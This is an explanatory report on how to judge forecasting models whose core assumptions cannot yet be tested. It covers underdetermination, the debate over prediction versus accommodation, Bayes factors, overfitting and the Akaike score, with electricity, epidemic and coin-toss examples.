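# Judging forecasting models whose core assumptions cannot be tested in advance

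## What makes a core assumption untestable in advance

A forecasting model is a procedure that uses information about the past and present to predict the future. The prediction may be a single number, a range or a probability, and the procedure may be as simple as extending a line on a graph or as complex as a large computer simulation. Electricity companies use such models to plan the next day's supply, health agencies use them to plan hospital capacity, and researchers now use them to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a given level of ability.

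Forecasters can check some models quickly. Someone who forecasts hourly electricity demand gets twenty-four results a day and will probably notice a bad model within weeks. Other models concern an event years away and rest on an assumption that nobody can check until the event is close or already past. People still have to decide how much to trust such a model, often before making an expensive choice that depends on it.

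### The parts of a forecasting model

*Forecasting data and methods*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, uses hourly electricity demand in a hot region as a worked example. The model's inputs are the facts the forecaster feeds in, such as the current temperature, economic strength, population and time of day. Its output is the forecast, say 9,000 megawatts at five in the afternoon. The formula connecting them has free parameters, which are numbers the forecaster sets from data or by judgement. One might be the extra demand for each additional degree of heat, which the forecaster can estimate from past summers.

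The core assumption is the claim the forecast depends on most, and the forecaster holds it fixed while adjusting the details. Here, it is that people will respond to heat next summer as they did in earlier summers. Auxiliary assumptions are supporting claims that the forecaster can change without giving up the core. Examples are that the weather station's readings match conditions across the region and that no large factory will close.

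Imre Lakatos made a similar division in his account of research programmes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out. In his account, scientists keep a "hard core" of propositions throughout and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses to reconcile the core with what they observe. For example, when Newton's theory of gravity gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the auxiliary assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and the search led to Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the calculations, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. No such planet exists, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit.

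The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes an argument by the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis has observable consequences only in combination with many others, so a failed forecast shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. If electricity demand comes in ten per cent below the forecast, the forecaster can blame the temperature readings or the estimate of factory demand and keep the core assumption, and may be right to do so. A core assumption is therefore hard to test even with plentiful data, and harder still in the cases this report covers, because the relevant data do not exist yet.

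### Trend models and structural models

A trend model is a forecast that someone makes by fitting a curve to past data and extending it. For electricity, it takes demand in any given hour as a function of demand in the hours before:

$$y_t = g(y_{t-1}, y_{t-2}, \dots) + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is demand in hour $t$, and the error term $e_t$ covers whatever the formula leaves out. Nothing about heat or population appears. A structural model represents the causes that the forecaster thinks produce the outcome:

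$$y_t = h(\text{temperature, economy, population, time of day}) + e_t$$

*Forecasting data and methods* gives several reasons why a forecaster may prefer a trend model to a structural model, which bases its forecasts on causes. The system may be poorly understood, or its relationships may be too hard to measure. A structural model also needs future values of its inputs, so forecasting next week's demand requires forecasting next week's temperature. And sometimes the trend model is more accurate. In practice, many structural models contain trend models, since a forecaster who needs next year's population will often get it by extending the past trend.

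The two approaches make different core assumptions. Someone who extends a trend can allow for a changing world. The usual assumption, according to *What can be forecast?*, another section of the textbook, is that the environment will keep changing in the same way. Someone who builds a structural model assumes that the listed causes are the ones that matter and will keep acting as they have. Adding causes to a model can make its core assumption easier to examine, because people can then dispute a specific mechanism, but the forecast still depends on that assumption.

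### Four obstacles to a test

Some events happen only once, such as electric cars first outnumbering petrol cars in a particular country. A model that forecasts the year this will happen cannot be scored on earlier occasions in that country, because there are none. Other countries may offer similar cases, but using them means assuming that they are similar enough. Even the eventual result may be weak evidence about the model. If the forecaster gave the event a 60 per cent chance of happening by some date and it does not happen by then, the model may still have been sound.

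An assumption may also matter only in conditions that have not yet been observed. Suppose the region's records contain no day hotter than 38 degrees, and the electricity company wants to forecast demand on a 45-degree day. Demand might keep climbing with each degree, or it might level off because every air conditioner is already running. None of the thousands of hours on record directly shows which would happen. More data of the same sort would make the estimate for ordinary days more precise but leave the forecast for the 45-degree day as uncertain as before.

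The commonest difficulty with growth curves is that rival models agree on everything observed so far. Take an invented outbreak with 100 cases on day 0, in which the total at first doubles every three days. One standard model of an outbreak that runs out of people to infect is the logistic curve,

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + \left(\frac{K}{100} - 1\right) 2^{-t/3}}$$

where $N(t)$ is the total number of cases by day $t$ and $K$ is the ceiling that the total finally approaches. While $N$ is far below $K$, the curve is almost the same as plain doubling, whatever the value of $K$.

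| Model | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100,000 cases | 3,100 | 50,600 | 97,000 |
| Ceiling of 1,000,000 cases | 3,190 | 92,900 | 766,000 |
| Doubling without a ceiling | 3,200 | 102,400 | 3,277,000 |

On day 15 the three totals lie within about three per cent of one another, a difference that an ordinary error in counting cases would hide. By day 45 the largest is more than thirty times the smallest. The early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, which is the parameter a health agency most wants to know. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, reach a similar conclusion about real epidemics: nobody can calculate with certainty when the number of infected people will stop growing until it has stopped. Forecasts are reliable only a short way ahead, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast.

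Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them while leaving infinitely many more. Most of these curves are absurd and no forecaster would propose them, so the problem arises when two of the remaining curves are both reasonable, as the two ceilings in the example are, and as rival curves for AI capability may be. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raise a similar objection to computer models of natural systems. Different models can produce the same results, and outside influences can always enter a natural system, so agreement with observation only partly confirms a model. They conclude that the model's predictive value remains open to question.

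Finally, a decisive test may come too late to act on. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task* points out that forecasters can properly evaluate a model only once they have the data for the forecast period. They can check a forecast of the next hour's electricity demand after an hour. But a company that must decide now whether to build a power station, based on a forecast of demand in fifteen years, can't check that forecast until long after it has spent the money. Whether the test comes too late depends on the decision as much as on the model. If the company could build the same capacity in two years, it could wait for more data before deciding, and the same assumption would be testable in time.

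### Untestable now and unfalsifiable in principle

A model can be scientific even if its core assumption cannot be tested in advance. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He objected that defenders of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could adjust their explanations afterwards to fit any outcome. Relativity, by contrast, made specific claims that observation could have refuted. A forecast that electric cars will outnumber petrol cars by 2035 meets Popper's criterion because we can already say which observation would refute it, even though we cannot make that observation until 2035.

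The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination draws the corresponding distinction for evidence, which may fail to decide between two theories either temporarily or permanently. Newton's physics gives an example of permanent failure. Its predictions are the same whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation could favour one version over the other. The failure is temporary for the two epidemic ceilings, which can be told apart after a month.

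A model can slide from the first condition into the second if, each time a predicted date passes, the forecaster changes an auxiliary assumption and announces a later date. Each version is falsifiable, but no outcome ever counts against the core assumption. Popper's objection to "ad hoc" repairs applies here, because the new claim explains away one difficulty and has no other testable consequence. Proposing Neptune was a good repair because astronomers could look for the planet where it was predicted to be. A forecaster who blames a missed date on a battery shortage has made a respectable repair if battery prices and delivery times can show whether there was a shortage. Forecasts without a date are even harder to test, because an event's failure to happen by any given year can't refute the claim that it will happen eventually.

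### Weighing evidence before the decisive test

While the decisive test is missing there may still be weaker evidence, and probability theory has a rule for weighing it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability that someone gives a model before taking the new evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence on the supposition that the model is true. For two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and evidence $D$, Bayes' rule is

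$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one model than under the other. The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds (Kass and Raftery, 1995, *Bayes Factors*).

In the electric car example, suppose that the event has a probability of 60 per cent by 2035 under model A and 30 per cent under model B. A reader who distrusts A starts with odds of 1 to 4 in its favour. If the event happens, the Bayes factor is 0.6 divided by 0.3, which is 2, and the odds become 1 to 2. If A and B are the only candidates, the probability of A rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so B is still more likely even though the result favoured A.

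When the factor is 1, the evidence does not change the odds. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describe such data as no evidence either way. The epidemic on day 15 comes very close to this. Both ceilings fit the case counts very well and make them about equally probable, so the counts give almost no reason to prefer one ceiling to the other. A forecaster who shows that one curve fits very well has told the audience little until they know how well the rival fits.

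The prior can matter just as much. One of Orloff and Bloom's examples is a screening test for a disease that affects 0.5 per cent of people. The test detects 99 per cent of those who have the disease and wrongly flags 2 per cent of those who do not. A positive result is strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 50, but it raises the odds of disease only from 1:199 to roughly 1:4, so the patient is probably healthy. When nobody has tested a model, much of the disagreement over it is about what the prior should be based on. The Bayes factor does not depend on the prior, so two people with very different priors can still agree on the factor by which a given result should change their odds.

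Small pieces of evidence can add up, because Bayes factors multiply. Three results with a factor of 2 each would turn odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 2 to 1. That holds only if, under each model, one result does not change the probability of the others, so three newspaper reports of the same sales figures count as one result. The calculation also compares only the models that someone has written down. Kass and Raftery's definition assumes that the data arose under one of two hypotheses. If a third is true, long odds in favour of the better of the two may mean very little.

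It may also matter whether the modeller already knew a result and whether they used it to build the model. A prediction is a result that follows from a model and that the modeller did not use to build it. If nobody knew the result at the time, it is an advance prediction. An accommodation is a known result that the modeller built or adjusted the model to fit. A result is use-novel if the modeller did not use it to build the model, whether or not anyone already knew it. Suppose the electricity forecaster sets the free parameters using the summers of 2015 to 2020. The results for those summers are accommodations. If the model then matches the records for 2012, which the forecaster had never consulted, the 2012 result is use-novel, and a correct figure for next summer would be an advance prediction. It is fairly easy to establish when a result became known, but Douglas and Magnus (2013) note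 in *State of the field* that it is harder to establish whether a scientist drew on a known result while constructing a theory. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a prediction deserves more weight than an accommodation.

An untested core assumption has not been confirmed by a decisive prediction made in advance. Any support for it must come from results the model already fits, tested theory that implies the assumption, a failed search for rivals, the record of similar models, or early signs that the rivals predict differently. Forecasters appeal to all of these, but they clearly don't provide equally strong support. What can justify confidence in a model without the decisive test, and how much confidence?

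## Why a successful prediction can count for more than a fit to known results

The nineteenth-century scholar William Whewell thought a theory deserved special credit for correctly predicting a result. Critics of the science of his day complained that anyone could adjust a hypothesis about unobservable things until it matched the data. Whewell replied that some theories also correctly predicted surprising results, that they could not have done so by chance, and that they must therefore be true. He also wanted the evidence to be varied as well as plentiful and accurate, as Lipton (1998) describes in *Cambridge Contributions*.

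John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them any weight. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it. Once the data arrive, they add to that reason, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data to support it. If the early proposal was a mere guess, Keynes said, making it before seeing the data adds no support.

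Suppose two electricity forecasters both claim that demand levels off above 40 degrees. One worked this out before a heatwave by counting the region's air conditioners, and the other fitted a curve to the heatwave's figures afterwards. On Keynes's account, we should trust the first forecaster more, but only because of the count. If she had done the same count a month after the heatwave, her claim would be just as well supported.

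The view that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing is not entirely satisfying. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" that evidence. She is plainly deceiving people. On this view, however, she has lied only about something incidental, and it is hard to explain why her colleagues should think worse of her results.

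### What counts as a prediction

Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when someone used the theory to predict it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists treat it as a sign of something else that matters, such as a simple theory or a reliable theorist. Keynes's argument, if it works, defeats strong predictivism but not the weak version, which even opponents of predictivism tend to accept. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Collins, who wrote a paper against the value of prediction, conceding that we can learn something about a theory's structure from its predictive success.

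People also disagree about what makes a result novel. On the temporal view, only advance predictions are novel. When Einstein used general relativity to account for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, astronomers had known about the shift for decades. The temporal view therefore wrongly groups his success with cases in which a theorist builds the known figure into the theory. Had astronomers first measured the shift in 1920, his result would have counted as a prediction, although the theory, the calculation and the measurement would have been the same.

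Elie Zahar therefore proposed use-novelty as the test and argued that Mercury's orbit passed it, since Einstein did not build his theory around the known shift. This test seems to make the strength of the evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions do not affect how well the evidence supports the theory. Earman and Glymour also dispute Zahar's history of the Mercury case. Douglas and Magnus suggest that when nobody can tell whether a scientist used a result, we should presume that she did, because an accommodated result still gives the theory some support.

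### What a successful prediction may be a sign of

Much of the modern discussion starts from a coin-tossing example in Maher (1988), *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses, lists the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down 100 results before any toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, and the same 99 results agree with it. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

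Maher's explanation is that a successful prediction is evidence about the method behind it. To keep the mathematics simple, he supposes that the predictor's method is either perfectly reliable, which we can call $R$, or no better than guessing. A guesser has one chance in $2^{99}$ of getting 99 tosses right, so for the person who foretold them

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{99 correct})}{P(\text{not } R \mid \text{99 correct})} = 2^{99} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)}$$

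$2^{99}$ is about $6 \times 10^{29}$, so even if we initially give the predictor a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method, the odds after 99 correct predictions are more than 600 billion billion to one in favour. Someone reading from a list gets 99 results right with or without a reliable method, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at one in a billion.

Maher says that prediction does not always have this advantage. We have to start out unsure about the predictor's method, because if we knew that the predictor was guessing, the next toss would still have an even chance of being heads. The circumstances of the test must also not reveal anything about the outcome. If the experimenter tossed the coin 100 times in advance and asked for predictions only when the last toss was tails, a predictor who got the first 99 right and then predicted heads for the last toss would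 certainly be wrong.

The weight of a successful record also depends on how many predictions it contains. Douglas and Magnus report an objection from Eric Barnes, who imagines a large community of coin predictors. If enough people guess, somebody will succeed, and that person begins to look like a lottery winner. It would take an absurd number of guessers to produce 99 correct calls, but real forecasters seldom have 99 results. If a thousand people call ten yes-or-no events at random, about one of them will get all ten right. If only one forecaster in a million has a reliable method and the rest guess, a perfect record on ten calls still leaves odds of roughly a thousand to one that it was luck.

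Douglas and Magnus give an example from astronomy of successful predictions without an explanation. Bode's law was a formula that fitted the sizes of the known planetary orbits. It then correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt. Nobody knew of a mechanism that would produce the formula, so when astronomers found Neptune far from where the formula put it, it was easy to regard the two earlier successes as flukes.

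Marc Lange replied to Maher by changing one detail of the coin example. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails, and both people say that the next one will continue the pattern. The person who read back the list of results now seems about as credible as the person who predicted them. Lange concludes that something other than prediction as such impressed us in Maher's version.

Lange draws on Nelson Goodman's idea of an arbitrary conjunction, a list of claims in which the truth of one gives no reason to believe the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." A random-looking string of coin tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so 99 correct entries give us no reason to trust the hundredth. When someone predicts the whole string, we suspect that the tosses are connected in a way we haven't noticed. When the tosses alternate between heads and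 tails, we can see the connection without the predictor's help. Lange suggests that scientists who build a hypothesis around known results often end up with an arbitrary conjunction, and that this makes accommodation look weak.

The early outbreak counts in the previous section had a visible rule, but they fitted several rules almost equally well. A visible rule is therefore not enough to justify extending a smooth trend, though someone might read Lange's reply as support for doing so.

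Peter Lipton argues that a scientist fitting a theory to known data "knows the answer she must get" and may force the theory to give it. A scientist who does not yet know the result has no such motive to fudge. The phlogiston theory is an example of forcing a fit. It held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston, and when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, its defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Hitchcock and Sober give a statistical version of Lipton's worry, in which the theorist overfits the data.

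Other scientists can check whether a theory has been fudged, but Lipton argues that scientists are imperfect judges of this, especially in their own work, so it helps to know whether the theorist had the opportunity to fudge it. Predictions can also raise suspicion. According to Finnur Dellsén, someone who has staked a theory on a predicted result has a reason to manipulate or fabricate the data, which is less of a concern with data that were known before the theory was built. Forecasters who decide whether their own forecasts came true clearly face this temptation.

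John Worrall's account bears most directly on models with an untested core assumption. He divides a theory into a core claim and parameters whose values the core leaves open. For example, light from a sodium lamp produces bright and dark bands when it passes through two slits, and physicists can calculate the light's wavelength from the spacing of the bands. The wave theory with this wavelength then matches the bands. But the theory left the wavelength open, so a different spacing would have led physicists to a different wavelength. The bands therefore support the claim that sodium light is a wave with this wavelength only for someone who has other grounds for thinking that light is a wave.

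Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. A result also supports the core if it follows from the core without adjustment, or once other data have set the parameters. For example, physicists who have taken the wavelength from the two-slit experiment can calculate the single-slit result with no parameters left to adjust. An example from astronomy needs no parameters. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, which follows if the earth orbits the sun and periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's followers, who kept the earth at the centre, had to add extra circles to each planet's path to reproduce this motion.

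The same reasoning applies to the outbreak. Suppose a health agency uses the first fifteen days of counts to set the doubling time at three days. The counts are excellent evidence that cases double every three days if they are doubling steadily, but much weaker evidence for the core assumption that cases will go on doubling. They still provide some support for that assumption, because no doubling time would have fitted counts that rose and then fell. A free parameter lets a model fit a range of possible results, and the wider that range, the less a good fit supports the core assumption.

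Worrall denies that it matters whether a theory or the evidence for it came first. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he argues that Maher's account, when examined, gives this order no scientifically significant role. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, finds two incompatible positions in Worrall's writings. The first counts a result as novel if the scientist did not use it to build the theory. The second counts it as novel if the theory has no free parameter that the result could set, whatever the scientist did. Schindler adds that anyone who holds the first position should value advance predictions most, because nobody can use evidence that does not yet exist. The second position seems more useful for judging a forecasting model, since outsiders can usually count a model's parameters more easily than they can find out what its author had seen.

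Roger White compares the theorist to an archer who may be aiming well or badly at the truth. He holds that a theory's agreement with the data is a matter of logic and has no cause, so it is a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that only the theory's truth could explain why it fits data that were not used to build it. We do need to explain why the theorist chose a theory that agrees. If she designed it to agree, that explains her choice and we learn nothing about her aim. If she did not, her success is evidence that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. White regards this as a case for strong predictivism, because even fully informed scientists cannot be sure how reliable their methods and instruments are, and so can still learn something from a successful prediction.

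Barnes focuses on the evidence on which someone endorses a theory, by publicly giving it a high probability, rather than on how the theory was made. A scientist who endorses a theory before the data are in shows that she has other reasons for believing it, and a successful prediction then supports those reasons as well as the theory. Keynes's argument is similar, but Barnes's conclusion is more favourable to prediction. Prediction is also a matter of degree on Barnes's view, since a forecaster who published a probability of 90 per cent has predicted more strongly than one who published 55 per cent.

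### When data used to build a hypothesis support it well

Ronald Giere took the extreme position that the data a scientist uses to build a hypothesis give it no support. He argued that the hypothesis was bound to fit those data, so they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which an urn contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose we draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back after each draw, and get black 620 times. We may then propose that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

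Deborah Mayo has an even simpler example. A teacher adds up her students' test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. Her claim would have fitted the scores no matter what they were. Giere's argument needs "no matter what" to mean that the claim would have fitted even if it were false, but a false claim about the average would disagree with the scores. For Mayo, a hypothesis has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false, and by this standard the average passes the most severe test possible.

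Her standard also rules out some accommodations. She discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, the investigators were likely to find some strong correlations by chance, so choosing those correlations as hypotheses afterwards would not have tested them. The data came first in both the classroom and the infant study, but the procedure in the infant study could more easily have produced a good fit to a false claim.

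Borderline cases are harder to judge. In 1919, two expeditions photographed stars during a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun bends their light. Two of the three sets of results supported Einstein and one seemed to refute him, but the astronomers discarded that one because they concluded that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends them, arguing that they used the evidence itself to establish that the mirror was faulty, while Hudson argues that there was legitimate reason to doubt that conclusion at the time.

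In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020), Mayo connects the dispute over whether prediction counts for more than fit to an old one in statistics. People who want a logic of confirmation want to judge a hypothesis from the hypothesis and the data alone, while those who worry about poor tests and ad hoc repairs also need to know other things, such as how someone arrived at the hypothesis.

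Howson's urn example does not quite refute Worrall, because it assumes that every draw has the same chance of being black. We have good reason to believe this about an urn, so we only need the data to estimate one number. If someone were swapping the tickets between draws, we might learn little about the next thousand draws from the first thousand, however well the hypothesis fitted them. Forecasters with an untested core assumption face a similar problem. They can use old data to estimate a number precisely, but often they can't show that the process that produced the data will continue.

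Howson also explains the appeal of prediction through prior probabilities. Suppose two rival frameworks each have a probability of 30 per cent. One implies a particular result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives that result. When the result appears, the second theorist sets the parameter to that value, and both theories fit perfectly. But before the result, the fitted version had a probability of only 3 per cent, because the framework's 30 per cent was divided equally among ten versions. The result therefore leaves the first theory ten times as probable as the fitted one. That difference comes entirely from the priors, not from one theory having predicted the result and the other having accommodated it.

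The argument works, but it still penalises the adjustable theory, by exactly the factor that its adjustability warrants. It removes the need to ask who knew what and when only if we can list the parameter's possible values and say how probable each was. We may be unable to do that for an informal theory, or for a model whose author tried several versions before publishing one. In those cases, a record of predictions gives us information that we could not otherwise get. Syrjänen (2023) also finds no general advantage for prediction.

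### What people and scientists do

Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, tested ordinary people's intuitions with a story about a patient and two doctors. One doctor hears the symptoms, diagnoses the invented disease Ebrosis and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 in a routine set of twenty will be positive. The other doctor hears the same symptoms and sees the same results before diagnosing a different invented disease, Morinus. The 101 participants, recruited online, read about both doctors in varying order. They rated the probability of each diagnosis and the reliability of each doctor, and gave reasons.

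On average, participants rated the predicted diagnosis as more probable, but the evidence was borderline, with p-values of 0.068 on one statistical test and 0.019 on another. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no preference. Participants also rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, with a p-value of 0.003 on both tests. Their written reasons for the probability ratings were more divided than these averages suggest. Twenty-nine people favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the accommodation and 59 had no preference. Those who favoured the prediction often said that the predicting doctor must have more expertise. Several who favoured the accommodation thought that he had made up his mind too early and was looking for confirmation.

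The experiment may have understated the effect. Both diagnoses rested on the same three tests, so one doctor's success could have made those tests look more informative and the other doctor's diagnosis more credible too. The participants also saw only one prediction, whereas the coin predictor had 99 successes.

Schindler surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, and asked whether a successful prediction or a fit to known results was better evidence for a theory.

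| Group | New phenomena correctly predicted | Both count the same | Known phenomena explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
| Philosophers of science | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |
| Social scientists | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |

These are not large majorities for a principle that many philosophers have treated as obvious, and among social scientists there is no majority for it. Schindler suggests that social scientists may differ because they undervalue prediction, or because they know from experience that reliable predictions about complex social systems are hard to make. His respondents chose to take part and may have been unusually interested in such questions. The wording also did not specify whether the explanation of the known phenomena was natural or a fudge, so some people may have preferred prediction only as a protection against fudging.

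Schindler also asked about ad hoc hypotheses, and only about a quarter of the scientists said that nobody should ever use them. More than half of each group accepted them in some circumstances, such as when there was no alternative, when they helped to develop a new theory, or as a temporary measure. About 60 per cent of the scientists agreed that a lack of independent empirical support marks a hypothesis as ad hoc, and more than half agreed that having many free parameters does. On Worrall's account, both features are weaknesses.

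Historians have tried to find out how scientists treated particular results, rather than what they say about evidence in surveys, and the findings are mixed. Stephen Brush concluded that physicists did not give the bending of starlight extra weight for having been predicted. He reached similar conclusions about the revival of the big bang theory and Hannes Alfvén's work on plasmas in space. Worrall found something similar with Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light. The theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which became one of the most famous predictions in physics. Yet the French Academy's prize commission paid more attention to how well Fresnel accounted for the pattern made by light passing a straight edge, which physicists had long known about.

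The periodic table is the best example of successful predictions counting for more than a fit to known results. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged 62 elements by atomic weight and described three missing ones in detail. Chemists were sceptical until the discoveries of gallium and then scandium, which matched two of his descriptions. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before the discovery of the third element, germanium. Maher points out that the evidence for the third element had grown only from 62 elements to 64, which is far too little to explain why chemists changed their attitude. He infers that the predictions had convinced them that Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns was a good one, although they had ridiculed it in 1866 when John Newlands used it.

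Even Brush agrees that advance prediction helped Mendeleev's theory gain acceptance. In a detailed history, Eric Scerri and Worrall argue that making the predictions before the facts were known was not important to its acceptance, and that the episode supports Worrall's account. Douglas and Magnus doubt that anyone can settle the matter, because Mendeleev's table made sense of many known facts while also producing its predictions. Some of those predictions were wrong. Argon at first seemed to threaten the table, and chemists responded by adding a column. This could easily have been an ad hoc repair, but it quickly led to successful predictions of neon and other gases.

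Whewell's claim that a theory which foretells a surprising result must be true also has counterexamples. Adams and Leverrier relied on some false assumptions when they calculated where to look for Neptune, and philosophers have found successful novel predictions in Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre of everything. Some philosophers respond by giving credit only to the parts of a theory that produced the success, which is a sensible rule for forecasts too. An agency that uses the first fifteen days of the outbreak to forecast day 18, and gets it right, has made a real advance prediction. But the forecast for that day is about 6,360 cases with a ceiling of a million cases and 6,400 with unlimited doubling, so the success supports the doubling time but gives almost no evidence about whether there is a ceiling.

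## Measuring how far known data support a model

When a model has no successful predictions yet, the main evidence for it is often its fit to past data. A flexible model can fit almost anything, so we need a measure of fit that accounts for flexibility. Statisticians have several, which a small example can illustrate. If someone tosses a coin ten times and gets heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, is the coin fair or biased?

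If the coin is fair, this exact sequence has a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.00098. If the chance of heads is $p$, the probability is $p^7(1-p)^3$. This is highest when $p$ is 0.7, at about 0.00222, which is 2.28 times the probability for the fair coin.

This does not show that the coin is biased. The biased-coin model has a free parameter, $p$, which can equal one half, so its best fit can never be worse than the fair coin's, even when the coin is fair.

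### Overfitting

Overfitting means matching the noise in past data, which makes new forecasts worse. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. We could say that the bus comes at about 12:00, or that its arrival times repeat in this three-day cycle. The cycle fits the data perfectly but would be a poor guide to catching the bus.

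The same thing happens if we adopt 0.7 for a coin that is really fair. Suppose the next ten tosses give five heads. The probability of that exact sequence is still 1/1024 for a fair coin, but only about 0.00041 with a bias of 0.7. Compared with a fair coin, the fitted value made the tosses we used to choose it 2.28 times more probable, but it makes the new ones 2.39 times less probable.

Some machine-learning models fit their training data exactly, noise included, and still do well on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that this is puzzling only to people whose concept of overfitting includes the expectation that simpler models will do better on new data. If a model counts as overfitted only when its close fit makes its forecasts worse, these models are not overfitted. A close fit is therefore a reason to check a model, but it does not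 prove that the model is flawed.

### Penny and Annie

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) uses this idea to explain when it matters how someone arrived at a theory. In its example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny proposes her theory after seeing the first part and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory that fits them. Should we expect Penny's theory to do better in future?

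If Penny and Annie have proposed the same theory, the order in which they saw the data plainly makes no difference to how well the data support it. If they have proposed different theories and we can examine both, we can measure how well each one fits the data, count its free parameters and compare the results. Knowing who saw the data first adds nothing to that comparison.

But suppose we know only that Penny predicted some data that Annie accommodated. We can't tell whether Annie overfitted. Penny probably didn't, because a theory that matched the noise in the first part of the data would probably have missed the second part. Hitchcock and Sober tentatively suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when its users don't guard against overfitting. They take no position on how often real scientific disputes resemble each version of the story.

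Annie has an advantage too, because she has twice as much data. Penny would have estimated the coin's bias as 0.8 from the first five tosses, while Annie would have estimated it as 0.7 from all ten. If both use the same sensible method, Annie's estimate is more likely to be close to the true bias. Penny's history is therefore most useful when we can't inspect the work.

### The Akaike score

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a simple way to compare models with different numbers of free parameters. We find the version of the model that fits best, take the natural logarithm of its likelihood and subtract the number of free parameters, $k$:

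$$\text{Akaike score} = \log P(D \mid \text{best-fitting version of } M) - k$$

A higher score is better. Akaike himself multiplied the whole expression by −2, so in many published tables a lower number is better.

The fair-coin model has no free parameters, so its score is just the logarithm of 1/1024, or −6.93. The biased-coin model's best fit scores −6.11, and subtracting 1 for its free parameter leaves −7.11, slightly below the fair coin's score. To overcome the penalty, the best-fitting bias would have to make the data about 2.72 times as probable as the fair coin does, but it makes them only 2.28 times as probable. Eight heads would have reversed the result.

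Norton explains why we subtract exactly 1. Suppose we estimate a coin's bias from many tosses. On average, the log likelihood of our estimate is half a unit higher than that of the true bias on those tosses, and half a unit lower on a fresh set of the same size. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by an average of one unit. Each further parameter adds another unit.

This derivation assumes that the true chance of heads is one of the values the model allows and is the same on every toss. It also assumes that the tosses are independent and that there are many of them. Ten is too few, and statisticians have an adjusted version of the score for small samples. With 100 tosses, Norton finds that the fair coin scores higher when the number of heads is between 43 and 57, which seems about right.

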